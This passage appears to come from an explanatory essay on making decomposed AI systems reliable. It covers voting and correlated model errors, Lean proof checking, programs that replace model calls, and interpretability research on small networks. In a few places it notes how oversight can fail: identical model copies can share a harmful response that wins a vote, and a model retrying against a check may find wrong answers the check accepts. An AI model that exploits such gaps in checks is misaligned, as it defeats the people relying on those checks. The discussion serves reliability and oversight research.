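Requiring a larger lead in votes helps if each sample is right more than half the time, but makes failure more certain if it is right less often than that, at least when the wrong samples all give the same answer. If the wrong samples are scattered over many answers, the right one can still win with less than half of the votes.

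gpt-4.1-mini, the model that made a million correct moves, often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly when sampled on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. When at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer to a graduate-level science question with four options, that answer was wrong 28–43% of the time for gpt-4.1-mini and 48% of the time for the larger gpt-4.1. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 of the questions, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions both figures are rough.

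Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote among 64 on 198 questions from the same collection. For two small models, voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The averages still rose because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. Voting hurts when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a large vote is almost never right.

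Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so the parameters stayed the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of ten-option questions, the rate for the larger model rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Voting therefore had fewer mistakes to correct, but the remaining ones were harder to correct. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

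Some models hardly vary from run to run. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Extra runs of such a leaf cost money and add almost no information.

A builder can find out in advance how much voting will help. The builder samples the leaf many times on each of a set of questions with known answers, then counts the questions where the most common answer is wrong. More votes won't fix those errors. The 60,000 clean tests must also use 60,000 different inputs, since repeating one easy question shows only that the leaf can answer that question.

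### Asking different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, an alternative is to ask several different models. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble at mostly different positions in the checkers puzzle, so a mixture of models might have avoided some of the hard steps. They didn't test a mixture, and evidence from other kinds of question is less encouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes without those mistakes being more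 independent.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to everyone. Ding used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's preference for particular option letters. On 15 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to ten (67%), compared with the 31% expected from their letter preferences alone. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. The overlap for Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

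*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for what such a committee is worth. If the errors of *v* voters have a correlation of *r*, their vote is about as steady as that of

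*v* / (1 + (*v* − 1)*r*)

independent voters. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more barely helps. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, so by this formula the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the study gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

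Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, among models judging other models' answers, those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate votes. Builders therefore have to measure which models make different mistakes on their task.

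Software engineers had the same hope decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and every version went through a million tests. Many failed on the same inputs, and the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli added that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no practical experiment could show that versions fail independently. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have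 made them cheap to write.

### What reliability leaves unexplained

At almost every Hanoi position, we can predict gpt-4.1-mini's move from the strategy alone, without knowing how the network carries it out.

This gap in our knowledge matters when the model's record has an exception. Meyerson and colleagues report that a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest "for no apparent reason". The sample replies show that the model read a list from the wrong end at step 10,241, but not why this happened so often there and not at thousands of similar positions. Someone who understood how the network reads the list might have identified that step before the run began.

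The checkers experiment is a small example of what understanding adds. After Pushkin and Abbé noticed that the models miscount long blocks of identical letters, they could suggest which positions would be hard and propose a remedy, such as numbering the checkers. They haven't tested the remedy, and the explanation is partial, but unlike a score, the explanation applies to puzzles nobody has tried yet.

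Voting doesn't make a run easier to read, either. The trace of the Hanoi run contains more than three million replies, most of them probably at least 256 tokens long, so the whole trace is roughly 800 million tokens. A reader can at least look where votes were disputed, but a unanimous vote shows only that the samples agreed.

Meyerson and colleagues expect tiny leaves to improve safety because each has a limited view of the task and using several independent copies makes it harder for models to collude. The limited view restricts what a leaf can do, but copies of one model can make the same bad choice without colluding because they share the same parameters. If training has given the model a harmful response to some rare input, most of the copies may produce it, and that response would then win the vote. Even 60,000 clean tests won't reveal it if none of them contains that input.

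## Can code check the leaf's output or replace the leaf?

From sixty thousand clean tests, a builder can estimate how often a leaf is wrong on average, but not whether the answer it has just given is right. For some subtasks, ordinary code can check each answer before the system uses it. Suppose a leaf has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and it returns 89 and 97. Code can confirm the answer by multiplying them, whether the network reasoned, remembered or guessed.

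With a check like this, the leaf can be much less accurate. If each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, and the code never accepts a wrong answer, the system can keep calling the leaf until an answer passes. That takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a leaf that is right 10% of the time needs an average of ten calls to produce a correct answer. Voting with the same leaf would almost always fail if the leaf's wrong answers agreed with one another.

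Most checks do accept some wrong answers. If a share *f* of them gets through, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *f* at 1%, this comes to about 0.1% for a leaf that is right 90% of the time, and about 8% for a leaf that is right 10% of the time. A weak leaf therefore needs a stricter check. The formula assumes that wrong answers get through by chance, but a model that receives the error message and tries again may instead find a wrong answer that the check accepts.

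A type check, like the schemas mentioned earlier, covers only the form of an answer. Recomputing an invoice's total catches bad arithmetic but not a line the leaf left out. A proof checker, by contrast, can cover every case of a general statement, which is why mathematics provides the clearest examples of trustworthy answers from a network that nobody understands.

### Proofs that nobody has read

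On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, with the company's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He provided roughly 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean instead of a conventional proof. Reading them at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

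Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct.

To use it, someone first states the theorem in Lean and defines any terms missing from Lean's libraries. The model then writes a proof in which each step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. For example, it rejects a proof that concludes B from "A" and "A implies B" unless both are already established. Comments and plausible explanations don't affect the result. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of what wrote the proof.

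Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since 1979. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The permanent differs from the determinant only in the signs of its terms. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers. Confidence in the theorem came from the checkers, since Anthropic's notes, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, state that "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

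Checkers can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let a false proof through in the summer of 2026, which the developers fixed within about an hour of the report. Separately written kernels reduce this risk, because two programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust.

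The search for a proof can stay hidden. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results that an early version of Astra had found. Willison (2026) notes that the Lean files are public, while the model's original reasoning is not. OpenAI did publish the model's reconstruction of how it found the proofs. That account may be as unfaithful as any other written reasoning, but an error in it wouldn't affect the theorems.

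### What a person still has to read

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement in the file, but a person has to judge whether that statement says what was intended. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no account is ever overdrawn, and someone writes in Lean that the balance minus the payment is at least zero. If both are natural numbers, the kernel will accept a very short proof, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem holds even when the payment is larger than the balance, so it doesn't guarantee what the bank wanted.

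*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a reader needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much shorter than the proof. For OpenAI's ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. One file lists where each statement is and which axioms its proof uses.

A proof's assumptions need the same attention. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out one kind of quantum speed-up. An unreleased Anthropic model wrote the proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that, according to the company's notes, a human reader has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. One of the theorems also depends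 on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized in Lean.

A proof can also come with a paper that doesn't explain it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem holds are therefore studying an argument that the kernel didn't check. A decomposed system can have the same fault if code checks a leaf's answer but the trace shows an explanation that the leaf wrote separately.

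### Correct but not understood

The theoretical computer scientist Henry Yuen works on the problem behind another of OpenAI's results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper has pages of routine set-up and then introduces the crucial idea as if it were obvious. Yuen also writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, believed the AI's proof before he understood it. He did so because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already worked through the argument (Aaronson 2026). Working through a proof can be slow. Dana Moshkovitz had studied another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, since about 2009. When OpenAI released a proof, Moshkovitz spent several weeks on almost nothing else, with help from other specialists and from GPT-6 Astra. A three-hour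 lecture on the proof then covered the new construction but didn't reach the analysis of why it works. This work helps specialists understand the proof, but it needn't teach them anything about how the network found it.

A builder whose leaf passes a strict check can vouch for the answer but may not know which other questions the leaf could handle. The committee for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worries about authors in much the same position. AI tools can now write papers that solve important problems for people who don't understand the problem or the field. The committee expects that such authors couldn't explain their result, answer questions about it or name the natural next steps, so it requires a video in which an author presents the work.

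### Writing a program once

Even with a perfect check, the system needs a network call for every answer. For some subtasks, a model can write a program that replaces those calls.

In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a model turn each word problem into a short Python program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. In the earlier problem, Anna has 13 coins, three fewer than twice as many as Ben, so the program would calculate (13 + 3)/2 and return 8. The researchers also replaced the numbers in a set of school problems with much larger ones. This lowered the accuracy of the model Codex from about 66% to under 25% when it reasoned in words, but only from 72% to about 61% when it wrote programs. Arithmetic had been a large part of the difficulty, and the interpreter did it without error.

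*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) used the same division to make written reasoning more faithful. A model translates the question into plain-language subquestions and code, and a solver such as the Python interpreter runs the code to produce the answer. The answer therefore has to follow from the code, whereas a final model call could give an answer that doesn't follow from the written steps. The method beat ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that the translation remains opaque. If the model mistranslates the coin problem as 2 × 13 − 3, the interpreter will return 23 without any warning.

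Later results also favour code for the mechanical part of a task. The models that Somov and colleagues tested became much more consistent with their own lists when an external tool did the final calculation. But in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues compared code with textual reasoning on 14 tasks and found that code sometimes did worse even where a program could have solved the task. No method they tried reliably got models to write code when they should.

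All these systems write a new program for every question, so each run still begins with a network computation. If the subtask always has the same form, the model can write the program once and reuse it. For example, a system that uses a leaf to process 100,000 passages about mountains relies on 100,000 network computations that nobody can follow. If the model writes a program to do this instead, the system relies only on the one computation that produced the program. Nobody knows why the model wrote that particular code, but people can read the code and see how it processes each passage.

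The program for the mountain lookups might return the name of a state if exactly one appears in the passage, and "not stated" otherwise. It would handle the passage about Contra Costa County, California, correctly. For a Nevada peak with a view into California, it would return "not stated", which is unhelpful but not false. If a passage reads "Mount Diablo in Jamaica attracts many visitors from Florida", it would return "Florida". Anyone who reads the program can predict that mistake, and correcting it once will prevent it in every later run. The program also can't work out the whole question or be swayed by a remark from the user.

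Arora, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a large scale in *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views of Heterogeneous Data Lakes*. Their system extracts facts from collections of documents. A model reads a small sample and writes functions that process the rest, which reduced the amount the model had to read by a factor of about 110. Single functions were much less accurate than having the model read every document. When the system generated many functions and combined their results statistically, it was more accurate than having the model read every document. But a weighted combination of many functions is much harder to follow than one function.

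### Programs that pass their tests

A program that nobody has read closely is only as trustworthy as its tests, which cover only some inputs. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so thousands of tests on recent dates will pass, but it will be wrong about 2100. If the same model writes the tests, it may build the same mistake into the expected answers. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

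A proof about a program can cover all of its inputs, as the one for con-leche does. Such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, which is easy to write for checking leap years and very hard to write for "find the state where the passage places the mountain".

Without a formal statement, the main safeguard is a person reading the program, and length becomes a serious problem because models can easily write more than anyone will read. De Moura says Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 13 million lines long, and a proof of another theorem is over 50 million. For a proof, this length mostly adds computing time, because the kernel checks every line and the person reads only the statement. A 50,000-line program with no formal statement may be deterministic and take little compute to run, but its users may still understand its behaviour about as poorly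 as they understood that of the leaf it replaced.

### Which leaves can code take over?

How much code can do depends on whether someone can write down what makes an answer right.

| Kind of subtask | Example | What code can do | What is left to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | Add up the tax on 40 invoices | The whole subtask | Writing the program once |
| Search with a checkable result | Find two factors of a large number | Check any proposed answer | Finding a candidate |
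| Extraction from a source | Quote the sentence that gives a mountain's location | Confirm that the sentence is in the passage | Choosing the right sentence |
| Relevance judgement | Decide whether a paragraph helps to answer a question | Confirm that the answer is Yes or No | The judgement |
| Open-ended evaluation | Decide which of two essays argues better | Check length and format | Almost everything |

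In a search, code can usually check a success much more easily than a failure. If a leaf returns two factors of a number, code can check them with one multiplication. If the leaf reports that there are none, checking that requires a separate proof or a complete search. A builder should therefore treat "none found" as an unchecked answer.

When a leaf extracts a quotation, code can reliably catch invented text by comparing the quotation with the source, but this doesn't show whether the leaf chose the right sentence. A leaf could quote a real sentence about the view into California as evidence that a Nevada peak is in California, and the check would pass. The check also wouldn't reveal a second sentence that contradicts the quoted one. If the leaf must return its answer along with the quotation, a person can often quickly see when the quotation doesn't support the answer.

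Relevance is harder to check because nobody can state the rule in full. In Ought's tutorial, a leaf decides whether each paragraph of a paper describes the people in a trial. Anyone could fully understand a program that looks for the word "children", but it would miss a paragraph about "participants aged 6 to 59 months" and accept one that mentions the children's hospital where a researcher works. A builder can compare the leaf's judgements with people's on a sample of paragraphs, but this is testing again and has the same limits.

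People may disagree about which of two essays makes the better argument. Code can measure features that often accompany a good argument, such as the number of sources, but a system trained on that measure will learn to add sources. The builder can make part of the work checkable by having the leaf quote the passages it based its choice on. Code can then confirm that the quotes appear in the essays, but the judgment that one argument is better still comes from the network.

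## How small must a network be before it can be fully understood?

When code can't check a leaf's answers, another option is to examine the leaf's network and work out what it computes. Nobody can yet do this for an entire large model, so researchers have tried it on much smaller ones.

A leaf is auditable if a person can explain or prove how it behaves on every permitted input, without relying on a sample of tests. The line of code that returns the first state named in a passage is auditable, but the model that made a million correct Hanoi moves isn't, because those moves cover only the positions it was given. How small a network must be to be auditable depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

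### Deducing a network's accuracy

The strictest standard in use comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation of a network's success has to be a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the accuracy deduced from the network's weights instead of measured on examples. (Weights are the parameters that connect one part of a network to another.)

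A mechanistic estimate can be nearly worthless. For example, someone could estimate that a network choosing among ten options is right 10% of the time without examining it. ARC therefore compares the estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat, since 10,000 random examples take a fraction of a second to run on a tiny network and would measure an accuracy of 95.3% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many slightly altered copies of the network.

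ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's success still looks like coincidence after an explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. If every output were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, which is 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out features of the circuit makes the result less surprising, but each feature adds some surprise of its own, because the circuit could have been built differently. A feature that was one of two equally likely options adds one bit.

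| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the circuit's two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other half also has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

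Together, the patterns in the last row mean that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. If the top half computed "A and B", for example, the bottom half would compute "not A, or not B". One of the two is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. The explanation takes one bit for the last gate, 15 for the pairs of places where a NOT gate could go, and seven for the pairs of AND and OR gates.

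ARC counts a network as fully understood once the total surprise is as low as the amount of selection that went into the network, also measured in bits. If only one network in 1,024 has the weights that training selected, that is ten bits of selection. Even an inelegant explanation can pass. If a network has merely memorised which state each mountain is in, a table of mountains and states is enough, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise.

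### Ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time, updating a few running values, called hidden neurons, at each step. After the last number, the network computes a score for every position, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

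The smallest of them reads lists of two numbers, so it only has to point to the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. ARC's analysis also led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake, and this version is the easier one to follow. Call the two numbers *x* and *y* and the hidden neurons *P* and *Q*. After the first number,

*P* = max(0, *x*) and *Q* = max(0, −*x*).

After the second number, the new values are

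*P*′ = max(0, *y* − *P* + *Q*) and *Q*′ = max(0, *P* − *Q* − *y*).

*P* − *Q* equals *x* for every *x*, so the new values are max(0, *y* − *x*) and max(0, *x* − *y*). The score for the first position is *P*′ − *Q*′, which equals *y* − *x*, and the second score is *x* − *y*. For the list 3, 5, the neurons go from 3 and 0 to 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The same algebra covers every pair of different numbers, so nobody needs to test individual pairs.

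All ten parameters of the hand-built version are 1 or −1, but the trained values are less tidy. In the trained network, the second position's score minus the first's equals *ax* − *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive but change between six regions of the plane of possible lists. In four of these regions, the network is right even though *a* and *b* differ. In the other two, it is always right only if *a* equals *b*, and training made them equal only to about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when the difference between the list's two numbers is tiny relative to their size.

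The error rate follows from this. ARC draws both numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so every direction from the centre of the plane is equally likely. The lists that the network gets wrong fill two thin wedges beside the line *x* = *y*. Together these take up an angle of 1/2,048 out of a full circle of 2π, so the error rate is about

1 / (2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000.

The measured rate is very close to the deduced one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to estimate it as accurately, while the deduction takes only a few arithmetic operations.

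| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four parameters linking the hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a* and *b* is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The match between *a* and *b* in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because *a* and *b* would hardly ever be so nearly equal by chance. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network.

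### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking each region works for a list of two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters that takes lists of three numbers, ARC reduced the checking by using approximate symmetries among the weights. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network too, but is less sure.

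The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and reads lists of ten numbers. Checking regions is infeasible here, so the researchers looked for neurons whose function they could describe, and found five. One approximately computes how far the largest number so far is above the latest number. A second does the same but ignores the number just before the latest. If the list so far is 4, 9, 7, the first neuron gives 9 − 7 = 2 and the second gives 7 − 7 = 0. The values differ because the ignored number, 9, is the largest, so the largest remaining number is the second-largest in the list.

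ARC used this idea to build a network by hand. It has 22 hidden neurons, computes the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn, and is 99% accurate. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't work in quite the same way. The descriptions of five of these neurons are approximate, and less accurate for the more complicated ones. Most of the other 11 have dense connections and no known counterpart in the hand-built network.

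| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built version | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The researchers know a good way to do the task in the last row and can build a more accurate network, but they can't explain the one that training produced. ARC would consider an estimate for this network that only matched sampling a major breakthrough, and has made finding one a public challenge.

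Two readers made some progress. One found that the values of four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so few neurons can be ignored. This reader also found that the network is always right when every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Once the positions of the largest two are fixed, the computation is close to a chain of multiplications and additions, but the chain is different for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions. Much of this came from observing the network as it ran, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights.

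### Proofs and best guesses

Before AlgZoo, some researchers had tried to prove how accurate a network was. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to pick the largest number in a list. They then wrote several proofs, each of which guaranteed a minimum accuracy for the network.

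A proof can establish the network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but such a proof is extremely long. A proof can also be a single line if it claims only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, the researchers used what they had learned about the network's structure, and the better they understood it, the shorter the proof they needed for the same guarantee. ARC regards this as good evidence that short proofs explain more than long ones.

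ARC nevertheless doubts that proofs will work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst effect that any interaction between two parts could have, even if the interaction has nothing to do with the task. These allowances add up, so the guaranteed accuracy falls far below the real accuracy. Proving that something has no pattern is also very hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is clearly the best guess, because nobody has found a pattern that would change it. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and revising the estimate if more is found.

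Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimated the performance of a transformer that picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. The network has about 8,500 parameters and more than 10<sup>17</sup> possible inputs. Wu's program tracks how the values inside the network are distributed, summarises each distribution by ten typical values, and often treats two quantities as independent when they may not be. In about three seconds, it estimated that the network assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, compared with a measured average of 0.99990.

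The method was less accurate on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to their parameters, where its estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Testing a few hundred random examples would probably have given closer estimates. Wu had not yet counted the bits in the explanation, but strongly suspected that they would exceed the limit for full understanding. A very accurate estimate can still depend on more coincidences than a full explanation would allow.

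### Why random networks are easier

Researchers can now beat sampling on much larger networks, but only if the networks are untrained, so size is not the only difficulty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer and all the weights are random. A typical one had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 328,000 weights.

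The task was to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, instead of sampling inputs and running them through the network. It tracks each neuron's average, how the neurons vary together and, in the versions that need more computing, how the distribution departs from a bell curve. For the same amount of computing, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width of the layers.

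The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computing as 5,700 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event. A similar method for trained models could help with the rare failures that testing misses.

Random weights help because each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, so chance effects mostly cancel, especially in wider layers. But training selects weights that work well together, and the network's accuracy comes from those arrangements. Someone who treated the weights of the 432-parameter network as random would have no reason to expect it to be right more than about 10% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing trained weights into a structured part and a random remainder, and think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training.

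The researchers conjecture that, with such a record, deduction could always do at least as well as sampling. One could then estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, which they admit is a bold claim. A leaf that reads text poses a further obstacle, because the method needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and nobody has one for passages about mountains.

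### Circuits that people can read

Many researchers use a looser standard. They ask whether a person can say what particular parts of a network do, and don't require an accuracy figure. This has let them study much larger models.

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because nearly every part connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in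 ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quotations. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, which are single values inside the network, and nine edges, which are the weights between them. It works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron is active after an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
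2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark the likelier next token, and a negative value a single one.

The model did this task almost perfectly when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, and very badly when they disabled only the circuit.

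Another circuit chooses how to close a list, with one bracket for a plain list and two if the list sits inside another one. One part detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over all the text so far, and a second head turns the result into a yes or no by checking whether it is above a threshold. Text without opening brackets lowers the average, so a long nested list can score lower than a short plain one. If each opening bracket scores 1 and every other token scores 0, two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, while a single bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1.

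Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would misread long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a plain list caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability, which nobody had analyzed this way, also misread the long lists. A test set of ordinary short lists would not have revealed this fault.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match frontier models. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. The explanations also cover only a small part of what the circuits' components do. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account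 uses four of them.

### Single weights and small pieces

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but those weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a single weight's role can be described across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One rule for a weight in the Python model was that the current word is "import" or "from".

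They then tested the best rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The table leaves out weights that are always zero and counts a weight only if its rule passed reliably on ten separate samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
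| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5 |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4 |

These figures probably understate how many weights have a clear role, because the rules could use only nearby words. A weight that could be perfectly described as mattering inside an unfinished quotation would still fail the test. But the rules describe only when a weight matters. Knowing that a weight affects the prediction after "import" doesn't explain what it contributes there.

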